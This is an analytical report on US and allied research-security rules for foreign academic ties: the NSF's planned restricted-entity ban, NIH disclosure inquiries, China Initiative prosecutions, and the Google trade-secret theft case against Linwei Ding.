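On July 8, 2026, NSF announced that it would no longer look for ways to approve projects with some partners. In a letter to the research community, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, it wrote that reducing the risk was "not sufficient" when a project involved an organisation on a US restricted-entity list. NSF based this on the government's decision to list those organisations and did not cite a failed TRUST plan. Ohio State University counted 12 lists in the letter's appendix.

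Under the ban, senior researchers may not work with a listed organisation, or with anyone it employs, on research that the NSF pays for. They also may not hold a post at a listed organisation, or receive research support from one, at any time during the award, even if the post or support is unrelated to the funded project. The professor could therefore go on writing papers with Fudan colleagues using other funding, but would have to resign the chair.

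A researcher might have to resign for a second reason. Taking a foreign post in breach of a US grant's terms is one of the nine conditions for a malign talent program. Once those terms include the ban, a researcher who accepts a chair at a listed Chinese university will probably meet that condition, even if the university demands nothing improper.

The researchers and a university official would certify compliance when they apply, and the university would have to find and stop prohibited activity before it spent any of the money. The law firm Steptoe (2026) warned that a false certification could lead to penalties under the False Claims Act, which punishes recklessness as well as deliberate fraud. The firm advised universities to stop letting academics prepare NSF applications on their own and to move the work to a central office. A university that follows this advice may refuse ties that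 the NSF would have allowed.

The ban had not taken effect by early December 2026. The NSF plans to introduce it with its new grant guidance during fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1. After receiving more than 3,000 comments on the June draft, the agency published a revised version on October 28 and took comments until November 27. FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, welcomed the revision because it ties the ban to specific lists and protects attendance at open international conferences. On December 4, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) still described the restrictions as proposed. According to the University of South Alabama's *Research Security*, however, the NSF has already begun to use them in some reviews.

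The July letter did not define "collaboration". Steptoe advised universities to consider joint papers, visiting scholars, shared data and projects with several institutions, and thought that even buying research tools from a listed company might count. The University of Kentucky told its researchers that the NSF seemed to be reading the word broadly and had indicated that the ban could affect co-authorship. The ban on collaboration matters more to most academics than the rule on posts, because many more of them have co-authors at listed universities than hold posts there.

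### The Defense Department and the NIH

The NSF wrote that it was following the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. That department issued new rules on March 9, 2026, that raised the number of lists its reviewers check from four to 13, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*. It had announced in January that it would keep a central record of its risk reviews.

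The Department of War defines collaboration much more clearly than the NSF does. In its decision matrix, a table officials use to decide how to treat different foreign ties, collaboration means only research that the proposal says the applicant will carry out with a listed organisation or its employees (Department of War, 2026). The department won't fund such research, or research that uses a listed organisation's equipment. An assistant secretary can waive Congress's ban on working with certain foreign institutions if a project serves national security.

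Older and looser ties lead to a risk review. If an applicant has held a post at a listed organisation in the past five years, or has a co-author there, officials must require some mitigation. Co-authorship alone is not a reason to reject a proposal.

The NSF's ban is stricter in one respect than the Defense Department policy it follows. The NSF would forbid an unpaid honorary chair at Fudan, whereas the Defense Department's table seems to call for mitigation. A paid post is riskier under the defence rules because it could make its holder an employee of a listed institution.

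The department has also looked for ties it had missed. On August 17 it ordered about 30 universities to review their foreign research collaborations within two weeks, according to *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations* (Braverman, Schroeder and Tom, 2026), a law firm's notice to its clients. Universities could search a database for names in that time, but they could hardly find out what each partnership involves.

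The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, reportedly uses a different trigger for review. Rock-Torcivia (2026) wrote in June, in *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration*, that the NIH was allegedly telling grant holders to ask permission before publishing with anyone at a foreign institution, whether Oxford or Fudan. About 40% of articles by US researchers in 2022 had international co-authors, so such a rule could mean thousands of requests about papers with no security interest. The review would also come late, since a co-author has normally seen the results before anyone asks permission to publish them.

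The NIH began requiring security training and individual certifications for applications due on or after May 25, 2026, according to Chapman University's *Proposal Preparation Updates From Federal Sponsors*.

Two proposals would go further. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed barring the use of federal grants for collaboration with a wide range of countries (Zhang, *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, 2026). The proposal received nearly 300,000 comments. Also in May, Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, introduced a bill to apply rules like the Pentagon's across the government (AIP, *The Week of July 13, 2026*, 2026).

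### Canada and Britain

Canada combines a list of institutions with a list of subjects. Its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern, which took effect in May 2024, applies to the federal research councils and the fund that pays for laboratories. The councils refuse a grant if the project aims to advance a sensitive technology and any researcher working on it currently holds a post at, or receives support from, a named institution. The government initially named about 100 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. The 11 sensitive areas include artificial intelligence and big data.

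The policy restricts research that advances a technology, not research that only uses it. A Canadian biologist who analyses cells with an existing AI model could keep a post at a named university, but a computer scientist who designs better models could not. This distinction avoids many of the pointless restrictions that a list of institutions alone produces. It is harder to apply to AI safety, because some methods for evaluating models also help to improve them. Researchers would have to decide whether such a method "advances" AI before signing the form.

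Britain concentrates on people arriving from abroad. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign students and researchers need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can work in subjects with possible military uses. Citizens of the United States, the European Union and several other allies are exempt. Officials review the risk of each application by considering the person and the proposed research together, but whether someone has to apply depends on nationality. The scheme would not cover a British professor's appointment at a university in Shanghai. In September 2026, as the government was preparing a wider strategy, Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026) reported academics' criticism of the tighter measures.

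The North American rules treat the same ties quite differently:

| Tie to a listed university | NSF: TRUST | NSF: planned ban | Defense Department | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid post held now | Review, perhaps mitigation | Forbidden during the award | Mitigation | Forbidden if the project advances a sensitive technology |
| Post that ended two years ago | Not a criterion by itself | Allowed | Mitigation | Allowed |
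| Joint work on the funded project | Review, perhaps mitigation | Forbidden | Forbidden, with rare waivers | Forbidden if the partner joins a project that advances a sensitive technology |

### What lists miss and whom they catch

Some early coverage, such as Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, described the NSF's ban as covering nearly all Chinese research institutions. The Department of War's research-specific list has more gaps. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* includes Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University in full, but not Peking University or Zhejiang University, both strong in AI. If the professor's chair were at Peking University, this list would not block it, even if the work, the contract and the colleagues were the same, and even though China's National Intelligence Law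 applies on both campuses.

Tsinghua University is perhaps China's leading centre for AI, but the list includes only its Center for International Security and Strategy, a policy institute that has held talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The list therefore omits Tsinghua's computer scientists but includes some of the people Americans talk to about avoiding an AI disaster.

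It can be unclear how much of a large organisation a listing covers. The Pentagon lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences "and select affiliates", followed by ten of its institutes and centres, including the Institute of Computing Technology. A researcher whose collaborator works at another of the academy's many institutes would need to ask a lawyer whether the ban applies.

The government drew up many of the other lists for purposes unrelated to research. Science and Technology Daily's *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, points out that one list mainly keeps companies out of the US military's supply chain and another keeps certain telecommunications products off the US market. The newspaper is not neutral, but it is right about this. One of the Defense Department's 13 lists is for enforcing a ban on imports made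 with forced labour.

The Select Committee on the CCP regards the ethics of working with organisations that abuse human rights as just as urgent as the security risk, and it complains that the Pentagon often let the researchers it funded work with partners already on federal lists. This is a serious argument for avoiding such partners, but it doesn't show that a mathematician employed by one of them will learn anything dangerous from a joint paper.

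Past ties are hard to regulate. The NSF's ban applies only to current posts, so the professor could leave Fudan in March and apply in April with the same friends, knowledge and habits. The Defense Department reviews posts from the past five years, but it checks them against its current lists. A researcher who left a respectable university in 2023 can therefore need mitigation because the government listed that university in 2026. The Department of Energy's approach is fairer because, according to a Boston University comparison of agency rules, it considers when the organisation joined the list.

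A list works best on a case like one the committee chairman raised in February 2026. A House report alleged that a Stanford professor did NASA-funded work with a researcher at the University of Science and Technology of China while holding a post at a high-pressure physics centre. The centre belongs to the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons, and both are on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist (Mayer Brown, 2026). If the allegation is accurate, the list was enough to identify a problem with that appointment without an expert review of the project.

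Visitors are a larger gap. Xueying Han's *Research Security in U.S. Federally Funded Science* (2026), published by the technology company Digital Science, looked at more than 3 million papers from 2016 to 2025 that acknowledged US federal support. Han compared the authors' affiliations with restricted-entity lists from the United States and allied countries. Of the researchers who had been affiliated with both a listed organisation and a US institution, 14,549 (48.2%) held the US affiliation for 24 months or less. These figures imply that about 30,000 of some 1.9 million researchers with US affiliations had both kinds of affiliation over the decade.

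Han worries that disclosure procedures may miss a visiting scholar's earlier tie, because visitors normally give their American host as their affiliation during the stay. This is plausible, especially since visitors are seldom among the senior people who must fill in the forms. But the 48.2% figure does not measure wrongdoing, and it is hard to interpret without a comparison, since many postdoctoral jobs last two years or less wherever the researcher comes from. Dates taken from papers are also rough, so someone who spent three years at a US university but published only in the last year could look like a short-term visitor.

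The study's other findings are reassuring. The share of federally supported papers with a listed affiliation fell by 30% between 2018 and 2025, and only 2% of researchers had a US and a listed affiliation in the same year. Han recommends matching checks to the sensitivity of the research, screening all researchers the same way and imposing a waiting period on some of those with recent ties. Digital Science would profit from more screening because it sells a screening product, Dimensions Research Security, to government agencies and funders. Still, its advice is less drastic than the NSF's ban, and screening everyone is fairer than singling out people with Chinese names.

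Risk review could handle most of these cases better than a list can. Reviewers could flag ties to Peking University, clear a harmless mathematician and ask what a visitor will be able to see. TRUST did not do all of this, because its check on affiliations also started from government lists and considered only current posts. Reviewers can be wrong or overworked, and two reviewers may treat the same professorship differently. Keiser wanted agencies to share information because several often fund the same scientist, who could otherwise end up with three separate mitigation plans.

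Neither method does much to detect a chair that a professor conceals. Under a ban, the NSF would still have to find it by comparing the application with papers, university websites and Chinese news stories, as it did under TRUST.

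## How funders, universities and prosecutors have handled undisclosed appointments

In July 2018 the NIH began writing to universities about scientists who seemed to have concealed foreign posts and grants. A few months later the Justice Department made Chinese recruitment of academics one of its priorities. Far more researchers lost their jobs because of the NIH's letters than because of the prosecutions, which got most of the publicity.

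### From an NIH letter to a lost job

By June 2021 the NIH had raised concerns about 214 scientists. Law enforcement agencies had referred 75 of them, and universities had reported 56 of their own staff. The NIH learned of the other 83 in other ways, such as from anonymous tips or when its staff noticed that a scientist's papers didn't match the grant records. These figures come from *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes* (Lauer 2021), a summary by the official who then oversaw the agency's grants to outside researchers.

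Comparing papers with grant records is easy, but it produces false leads. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that represents universities in these cases, says a researcher may co-write a paper that wrongly thanks a Chinese agency for funding. The grant file then looks incomplete because the researcher, correctly, never reported that funding to the NIH. The firm adds that other researchers accept authorship as a courtesy for work they had little part in, and officials may then take the paper as evidence of an unreported foreign project.

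The NIH sent its questions to the university because the university is the legal recipient of a grant. In December 2018, Wuyuan Lu, a tenured professor at the University of Maryland's Institute of Human Virology, received an email about his case from a research administrator. The NIH had listed his ties to Xi'an Jiaotong University and Fudan University, along with Chinese grants it believed he had received, and alleged that his NIH grant had supported work in China. The administrator described the lapse as a failure by both Lu and the university. The people questioning Lu therefore worked for an institution that was itself under suspicion and had a reason to blame him.

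The university then made its own inquiry and reported back. The NIH called this a compliance review and stressed that it was not a government investigation, but the agency could reject an answer it found unconvincing. In one of Lauer's anonymised examples, a medical school first told the NIH that its scientist denied receiving any foreign funds. The NIH challenged this, and the school found foreign grant applications in the scientist's name. The scientist claimed he had lent his name to help a former student and had never read the grant. The school concluded that he had played a major part in writing it and had spent far more time away than its rules allowed. It took action against him as his employer and refunded the NIH for salary it had charged while he was working abroad.

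Another scientist described a talent-program award as "just an honor, nothing more", but the employer found a signed full-time contract with $1 million in start-up funds, $250,000 a year for research, a salary of more than $100,000 and a housing allowance. A third obtained an NIH grant, had the same proposal translated and won a second grant for it abroad. He then translated his NIH progress report and submitted it to the foreign funder as evidence of what his foreign laboratory had achieved. His American employer repaid more than $1 million. The NIH chose these examples, so they are probably worse than the typical case, but they show why it didn't accept every claim that a post was honorary.

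By June 2020 the NIH had contacted 87 institutions about 189 scientists, 54 of whom had resigned or lost their jobs. Support from China was involved in 93% of the cases. A year later the NIH had contacted 93 institutions about 214 scientists. Of those scientists, 79 had resigned, retired early or been dismissed, and institutions had removed another 39 from NIH grants but kept them in their jobs. By early 2023, according to NIH figures published in Science, the agency had contacted institutions about 246 scientists, 103 of whom had lost their jobs.

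Most of the scientists had broken a disclosure rule. Lauer reported that 147 of the 214 had failed to disclose foreign grants and 119 had failed to disclose participation in talent programs; some had done both. Most of the 214 reviews were still open in mid-2021, but by then more than half of the scientists had already lost their jobs or their NIH grants. A few reviews may have stayed open only to settle repayments, but many employers seem to have acted before the NIH had finished.

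The totals also combine dismissals with resignations, and a resignation can leave an allegation unresolved. According to ProPublica's *The Trump Administration Drove Him Back to China*, the chemist Weihong Tan abruptly left the University of Florida in 2019 while it was investigating whether he had fully disclosed his Chinese posts and funding. He moved to Hunan University.

### Prosecutors and the China Initiative

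Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative on November 1, 2018, mainly to prosecute trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. He also told prosecutors to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers whom China might recruit to transfer technology. Prosecutors seldom had evidence that a professor had stolen a secret, and they usually charged professors with lying to the government, defrauding funders or breaking tax law.

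These charges are harder to prove than a breach of a disclosure rule. For a false statement to the government, prosecutors must show that the lie was deliberate and could have influenced an official decision (materiality). Wire fraud requires a scheme to cheat somebody out of money or property. A professor who hides a foreign post can deserve a penalty without having committed either crime.

| Researcher | Alleged tie | Charges | Outcome |
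|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Lieber, chemist at Harvard | Wuhan University of Technology and the Thousand Talents Program | False statements, false tax returns, unreported bank account | Conviction on all counts in 2021; six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine |
| Anming Hu, engineer at Tennessee | Beijing University of Technology | Wire fraud, false statements | Acquittal by the judge in 2021, after the jury deadlocked |
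| Gang Chen, engineer at MIT | Advisory and other roles in China | Wire fraud, false tax return, unreported bank account | Case dropped in 2022 |
| Feng Tao, chemist at Kansas | Fuzhou University | Wire fraud, program fraud, false statements | Four convictions in 2022, none of which survived |

Lieber was convicted because he had lied in answer to direct questions. His contract with the Wuhan university promised up to $50,000 a month and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory, but in 2018 he told Defense Department investigators that nobody had ever asked him to join the Thousand Talents program. He also hid Chinese income from the tax authorities, and jurors watched a recording in which he told FBI agents that he had taken some of it in cash. The first charge, quoted in the National Association of Scholars' *Harvard Professor Accused of Selling Out to China*, was only that he had made a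 "materially false, fictitious and fraudulent statement". Despite what that title suggests, prosecutors never accused Lieber of passing on secrets.

A law forbids NASA to fund joint work with China or Chinese companies. Prosecutors said Hu had hidden his part-time post in Beijing so that the University of Tennessee would certify that his NASA projects complied with it. The FBI had watched him for almost two years on suspicion of spying but found no evidence. After the jury deadlocked, Judge Thomas Varlan ruled that no rational jury could find that Hu had intended to defraud NASA. The agency had received the research it paid for, and prosecutors hadn't shown that Hu understood the funding restriction to cover him. The university suspended Hu after his arrest, then dismissed him, and reinstated him in 2022.

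The case against Chen failed on materiality. Prosecutors said he had concealed several Chinese roles when he applied for a Department of Energy grant. The department then admitted that it would not have withheld the money had it known about them, according to Basken, in *US pursues chemist’s China trial despite ‘ending’ crackdown*. As a result, prosecutors concluded they could no longer prove their case and dropped all charges.

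Song Guo Zheng, an immunologist at Ohio State University, hid positions and shares in foreign companies. In his case, by contrast, Lauer wrote that the NIH "would have most certainly not funded the grants" or would have taken other steps to protect them if it had known. Zheng pleaded guilty to making false statements and received 37 months in prison, a far heavier sentence than Lieber's. According to *Scientists as spies* (Vogel, 2023), the government also alleged that he had used his talent-program post to transfer knowledge from his NIH work to Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. His plea did not test that allegation because it covered only the false statements.

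Tao's case lasted longest. In August 2019 prosecutors accused him of fraudulently receiving more than $37,000 in federally funded salary while secretly working full-time for Fuzhou University, according to South China Morning Post's *US charges Kansas researcher Feng ‘Franklin’ Tao over ties to Chinese university*. Basken reported that before the trial, Judge Julie Robinson barred prosecutors from spending time on China's espionage practices, which she considered irrelevant to the charges. The jury convicted Tao of three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. Robinson threw out the fraud convictions because the funders had received the work they paid for and prosecutors had not shown that Tao's deception gained him any of the funders' money or property.

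Tao's remaining conviction was for a false form he had submitted to the University of Kansas. In July 2024 an appeals court overturned it too, by two votes to one. The majority held that the form was not material, because the Department of Energy and the NSF had no funding decision before them that it could have influenced. Prosecutors would probably find a similar case easier today, because funders now require senior researchers to certify their foreign ties before they can receive a grant.

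The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said the programme had fed a perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He denied that prejudice had driven the cases, but his denial does not settle the question. In future grant cases, the division would consider whether the researcher had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered, how it related to national or economic security, and whether a civil or administrative penalty was more suitable. If prosecutors had considered these factors in 2019, they might never have charged Hu, Chen or Tao.

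### Universities under pressure

Emory University in Atlanta acted quickly after the NIH asked about the foreign ties of the biologist Li Xiaojiang and his wife, who ran a laboratory together. In May 2019, it fired them both and closed the laboratory. It also removed their profiles from its website, according to the South China Morning Post's *Emory University in US fires scientists over undisclosed funding ties to China*. Li, who had worked there for more than 20 years, said Emory had given him no specific reasons. He also said he had disclosed his research activity to the university every year since 2012, the newspaper reported in *Scientist hits back at US university over ‘unusual and abrupt’ sacking*.

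A year later he pleaded guilty to filing a false tax return that left out income from China. The plea makes Emory's suspicions look more reasonable, but it doesn't settle what he had told the university or whether his wife deserved to lose her job. The university could have suspended them while it showed them its evidence and heard their response.

MIT, by contrast, paid for Chen's legal defence after his arrest in January 2021, and its president, Rafael Reif, publicly disputed part of the government's case. Prosecutors had counted $19 million from a university in Shenzhen as foreign funding for Chen. Reif explained that the money supported an agreement between that university and an MIT department, which Chen had helped to lead. MIT could say this with confidence because it had negotiated the agreement and kept the records. A university that doesn't hold its professors' foreign contracts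 is much less able to defend those professors.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Emory. MIT was responding to a public indictment in which its own agreement was part of the accusation, while Emory faced a confidential inquiry from the NIH, which funded much of its research. The NIH could not fire anyone at Emory, but the university could lose money if it protected someone who turned out to be lying.

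Universities also risk penalties under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. In 2019, the Van Andel Research Institute in Michigan agreed to pay $5.5 million to settle allegations that it had failed to disclose Chinese grants to two of its researchers and had then given the NIH inaccurate answers without checking them carefully enough. Ohio State paid $875,689 in a 2022 settlement described by JD Supra, a legal news service. An unnamed researcher there, whose funders included the Army, NASA and the NSF, had allegedly hidden a job at a foreign public university and membership of a talent program. Neither settlement was a finding of liability.

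Sometimes a university repays the grant. The *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) from the National Science Foundation's inspector general says that one university returned more than $347,000 after failing to supervise an award properly. The professor belonged to a malign talent program and held a post at a foreign university with potential military ties. The inspector general's *Case Closeout Memorandum* (2025) attributes the inaccurate disclosures to both the professor and the university.

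These payments give universities a reason to check disclosures before they reach the government. But a university that faces triple damages may also prefer to dismiss a professor under suspicion before finding out whether the omission was innocent.

### The NSF's six-year ban

In 2026 the NSF punished Tao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Florida. As an NSF program director from 2015 to 2017, he had taken part in awarding about $80 million for research on hardware, software and algorithms. The agency's inspector general concluded that he had belonged to a Chinese talent program called the Dragon Star Plan from 2012 to 2016 and had joined another, the Changjiang Scholars Program, in 2017, without telling the NSF about either.

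The inspector general's report also alleges that he made at least 16 undisclosed trips to China while working for the agency. These details come from *He Helped Hand Out $80 Million at NSF* (Smith, 2026), a conservative opinion site's article that relied on documents obtained by Bloomberg.

A program director screens proposals, chooses the outside reviewers and recommends which projects to fund. Tao Li helped award grants to at least seven scientists, including the founder of Dragon Star, who had allegedly concealed their own membership of the group. This was a serious conflict of interest, since the NSF could not keep him away from fellow members' proposals without knowing he was a member. The published findings do not show that he favoured weak proposals or passed on confidential ones.

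*Professor's alleged role in China programmes leads to ban from US funding* (2026) reports that the FBI told NSF leaders of its suspicions about Tao Li in 2019, about seven years before the investigation ended and the NSF acted on it. The Justice Department declined to prosecute in 2024. In May 2026 the NSF barred Li from federal funding, for six years according to the University of Regina's *Newsline Research Security* (2026). By August he was running an AI centre in China, so the ban may have little practical effect on him.

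The inspector general's office had a large backlog in those years. Allison Lerner, then its head, told Congress that foreign talent programs made up 63% of its investigations, The Washington Times (2021) reported. An NSF tally lists about 30 actions involving some 23 researchers, with $7.9 million recovered. Stoff, a former CIA analyst who took part in the 2019 briefing about Tao Li, has urged agencies to suspend grants and bar researchers more aggressively. Early suspension would have made sense for someone with power over other people's grants, but it is harder to justify for an ordinary grant holder whose paperwork only looks incomplete.

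In an earlier, partly similar case at the NSF, another former program officer belonged to a talent program whose members were applicants or reviewers for about 17% of the awards he handled at the proposal stage. He had disclosed foreign activities while at the NSF, which told him he could not take pay or hold an official title overseas during his service. He left the United States during the inquiry and did not reply to investigators, who closed the case without further action, according to NSF OIG's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021). His disclosure gave the agency a chance to set limits, which it never had with Tao Li. But the disclosure doesn't seem to have kept the officer away from proposals involving members of his own talent program.

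### The Saudi affiliations

Spain has had a scandal over second posts unrelated to military technology. In 2023 the newspaper El País reported that Saudi universities were offering leading scientists in Spain money, in some cases about €70,000 a year, to name a Saudi institution as their main employer in a database of highly cited researchers. Most of the scientists kept their full-time jobs in Spain.

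The Saudi universities wanted to rise in the Shanghai ranking, which bases a fifth of a university's score on its number of highly cited researchers. Each researcher counts toward the university listed as their main affiliation in the database. A scientist at a Spanish university could therefore count toward a Saudi university's score instead by changing that entry, without relocating.

Rafael Luque, a prolific chemist at the University of Córdoba, received the heaviest known punishment. The university suspended him without pay for 13 years because he had worked for other institutions, including King Saud University in Riyadh, while holding a full-time public post in Córdoba. Luque said that he had not personally profited from the Saudi tie and that Córdoba would fall hundreds of places in the Shanghai ranking without him.

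Luque listed his Saudi affiliation on his papers. Córdoba objected that he had taken on other work that his contract didn't allow. This is a conflict of commitment, and it would have been one whatever country King Saud University was in. The arrangement harmed Córdoba, which lost some of his time and some of the credit for his work. It also harmed anyone who relied on the ranking.

The American rules on malign talent programs probably wouldn't cover an arrangement like this, because Saudi Arabia isn't one of the four countries named in the law. An employer that wants to know where else its staff work therefore has to ask about appointments in every country.

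Luque's penalty was more than twice as long as Tao Li's, although nobody accused Luque of endangering national security or influencing public grants. The penalties are not strictly comparable, since Luque lost a salary and Tao Li lost access to federal funds. Still, a 13-year suspension nearly ends a scientific career, and a shorter one with an order to give up the other posts would have dealt with the breach.

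### Which procedures were fair

Researchers need to know what a rule requires before anyone punishes them for breaking it. The NIH began its inquiries in July 2018 but did not publish a detailed reminder that researchers had to report unpaid, visiting and honorary posts, as well as paid ones, until a year later. It maintained that the rule was not new. That may be right, but universities had long encouraged foreign posts and seldom asked for details. A scientist could understandably have thought that "other support" meant only money, but telling the dean that a full-time contract abroad was for "a few lectures" was not an understandable mistake.

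The NIH left each university to decide what to tell a scientist about the accusations. Lu received a list of the ties and grants in question, whereas Li Xiaojiang said he lost his job without learning the specific reasons.

Criminal defendants had the best access to evidence. Chen's lawyers could use the Energy Department's admission, and Hu's could question the FBI agent who had investigated him. Scientists in NIH reviews had no comparable right to see what the agency held or to question whoever had reported them. Some innocent scientists may therefore have had less chance to clear their names than defendants facing prison. Full trials are not a suitable model for employers, because they take years and leave defendants with large legal bills, and because employers can reasonably act on weaker proof than a criminal court needs. But employers could still have shown the scientist the papers,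 contracts and emails they were relying on and asked for a written explanation.

A 2025 NSF case came closer to a fair inquiry. The agency's Office of Inspector General (OIG) investigated an allegation that three professors at one university had hidden foreign money and posts. Investigators subpoenaed documents and found that one professor's case had no connection to NSF awards. They interviewed the other two, who explained their publication histories and showed that their disclosures had been accurate. NSF OIG's *Case Closeout Memorandum* (2025) records that the office did not substantiate the allegation and took no further action.

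Asking first also helps to identify people who are dishonest. A false answer to a direct question about a signed contract is much less ambiguous than an omission on an old form. Lieber and several of the scientists in Lauer's examples were asked and lied. A fair procedure would let people correct a first omission by a short deadline, with no penalty beyond closer checks, and treat any later lie as misconduct. Someone who has already spent the same grant money twice should not get this chance.

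Penalties were least consistent when the NIH left them to employers. Of the 118 scientists removed from NIH funding by mid-2021, 79 left their jobs and 39 did not. The difference may reflect how serious the cases were, but nobody published a severity scale that would let outsiders check. The NSF used a wider range of penalties. It stopped some researchers from reviewing proposals, recovered money and barred others from grants altogether. One researcher who ignored a subpoena was barred from funding and reviewing for three years (NSF OIG, 2024).

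Federal rules on such bans contain most of the protections that the NIH reviews lacked. The agency must give written notice with its reasons, allow 30 days for a reply and show that the facts are more likely true than not. A ban should generally last no more than three years, though the circumstances can justify a longer one. Tao Li's ban lasts six years, which is defensible for someone who concealed his ties while helping to distribute public money.

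The seven-year wait is harder to defend. Tao Li could have gone on applying for federal grants for most of that time if the allegations were right, and he would have spent those years under suspicion if they had been wrong.

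## Whether undisclosed appointments lead to the loss of protected knowledge

American authorities pursued researchers who hid foreign appointments largely because they feared that valuable knowledge was leaking abroad. The cases against academics provide little evidence of such leaks. One of the best-documented thefts of AI secrets by someone with hidden posts in China took place at Google, and the copying started about three weeks before the earliest known email about a job in China.

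### Hiding a post, sharing research and stealing secrets

Officials and journalists often run together three kinds of conduct:

- Failing to disclose an appointment breaks a duty to an employer or funder. It is a breach even if the holder does nothing in the second job except collect a title.
- Transferring open research means passing on results or methods that researchers are free to publish. This is usually legal, although it can break the terms of a grant.
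- Stealing protected information means taking something that its owner has a right to keep secret, such as a trade secret, a classified document or unreleased model weights.

An undisclosed appointment doesn't necessarily lead to the loss of protected knowledge, which can also be lost through a disclosed one. For example, a professor could hide a chair at Fudan University for ten years and teach only textbook material there, while a professor who declared the chair on every form could still take a frontier lab's working jailbreaks to Shanghai.

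Unpublished results are harder to classify. The House Select Committee is right that a collaborator inside a laboratory learns more than the published papers contain. But US law treats information as a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. In the Google case, prosecutors devoted seven paragraphs of the indictment to the company's guards, badge readers, network logs and staff training. A university group that discusses its failed experiments at open weekly meetings could not show similar precautions, so a visitor could learn a great deal there without stealing anything. Universities therefore probably lose more knowledge than prosecutions suggest, though much of it is knowledge they never tried to protect.

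### What prosecutors accused academics of

MIT Technology Review published a database of 77 China Initiative cases in December 2021. It classed 23 of them as research-integrity cases, in which prosecutors mostly accused academics of hiding Chinese posts or income. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets.

That act covers two crimes. Theft of trade secrets means taking them for the benefit of anyone other than their owner, and carries up to ten years in prison for each count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, and prosecutors must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. Rowe's law review study of prominent professors whom the government had prosecuted found that none had been charged with economic espionage, despite being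 labelled spies.

Sharing open research is not a crime, so no one could be prosecuted for that alone. The case against Song Guo Zheng, an Ohio State immunologist, did include an allegation of knowledge transfer, but he pleaded guilty, so the allegation was never tested at trial.

Prosecutors who suspect theft but cannot prove it may charge a false statement instead, so the lack of espionage charges doesn't prove that nothing leaked. But in at least one case, that of the Tennessee engineer Anming Hu, the FBI had looked hard for spying and found no evidence of it.

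The Department of Justice (2021) supported its focus on China with figures from its prosecutions. About 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and around 60% of trade-secret cases had some link to China. These figures are a good reason to take theft linked to China seriously, but they are little help in estimating the risk from a particular professor with a post there, because they leave out everyone who had such a post and stole nothing.

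### The theft at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on software that helps graphics processors (GPUs) run AI programs efficiently, so he had legitimate access to documents about the company's supercomputing data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential material to a personal cloud account on May 21, 2022. He copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

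Prosecutors said he moved 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, in roughly a year. The material covered Google's custom AI chips, the machines and network cards that connect thousands of chips, and the software that makes them work as one supercomputer. The seven categories of secrets in the charges include no model weights, jailbreaks or safety tests. The documents could help a company train large models, and Google had good reason to protect them, but leaking them would be less immediately dangerous than leaking a powerful model's weights.

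While he was copying the files, Ding was also building a second career in China:

| Date | Copying | Outside posts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Uploads begin on May 21 | None known |
| June 2022 | Uploads continue | Emails from the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, show an offer to make Ding chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month |
| December 2022 to April 2023 | Uploads continue | Ding joins meetings to raise money for Rongshu, whose head tells investors on April 17 that he is its chief technology officer |
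| May 2023 | Main series of uploads ends on May 2 | By May 30 Ding has founded a Shanghai company, Zhisuan, and is running it |
| November 2023 | None alleged | Ding presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| December 2023 | Ding uploads more files and downloads the stolen secrets to his own computer | He prepares an application to a Shanghai talent program |

Zhisuan planned to build software for managing the clusters of chips that train large models. In a document for Zhisuan's chat group, Ding cited the company's experience with Google's platform and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

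Google noticed the new uploads that Ding made from China on December 2, 2023. On December 8 he told an investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all the Google material he held. He did not mention the earlier uploads or his two companies. That same day, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance in the United States to make it look as if he was at the office.

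Ding resigned on December 26. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he had downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks earlier, which must have been after he signed the statement that he had deleted everything.

Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had appeared at the Beijing investor conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7. The FBI searched his home on January 6.

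### The verdict and the sentence

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and later expanded the case to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secrets. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

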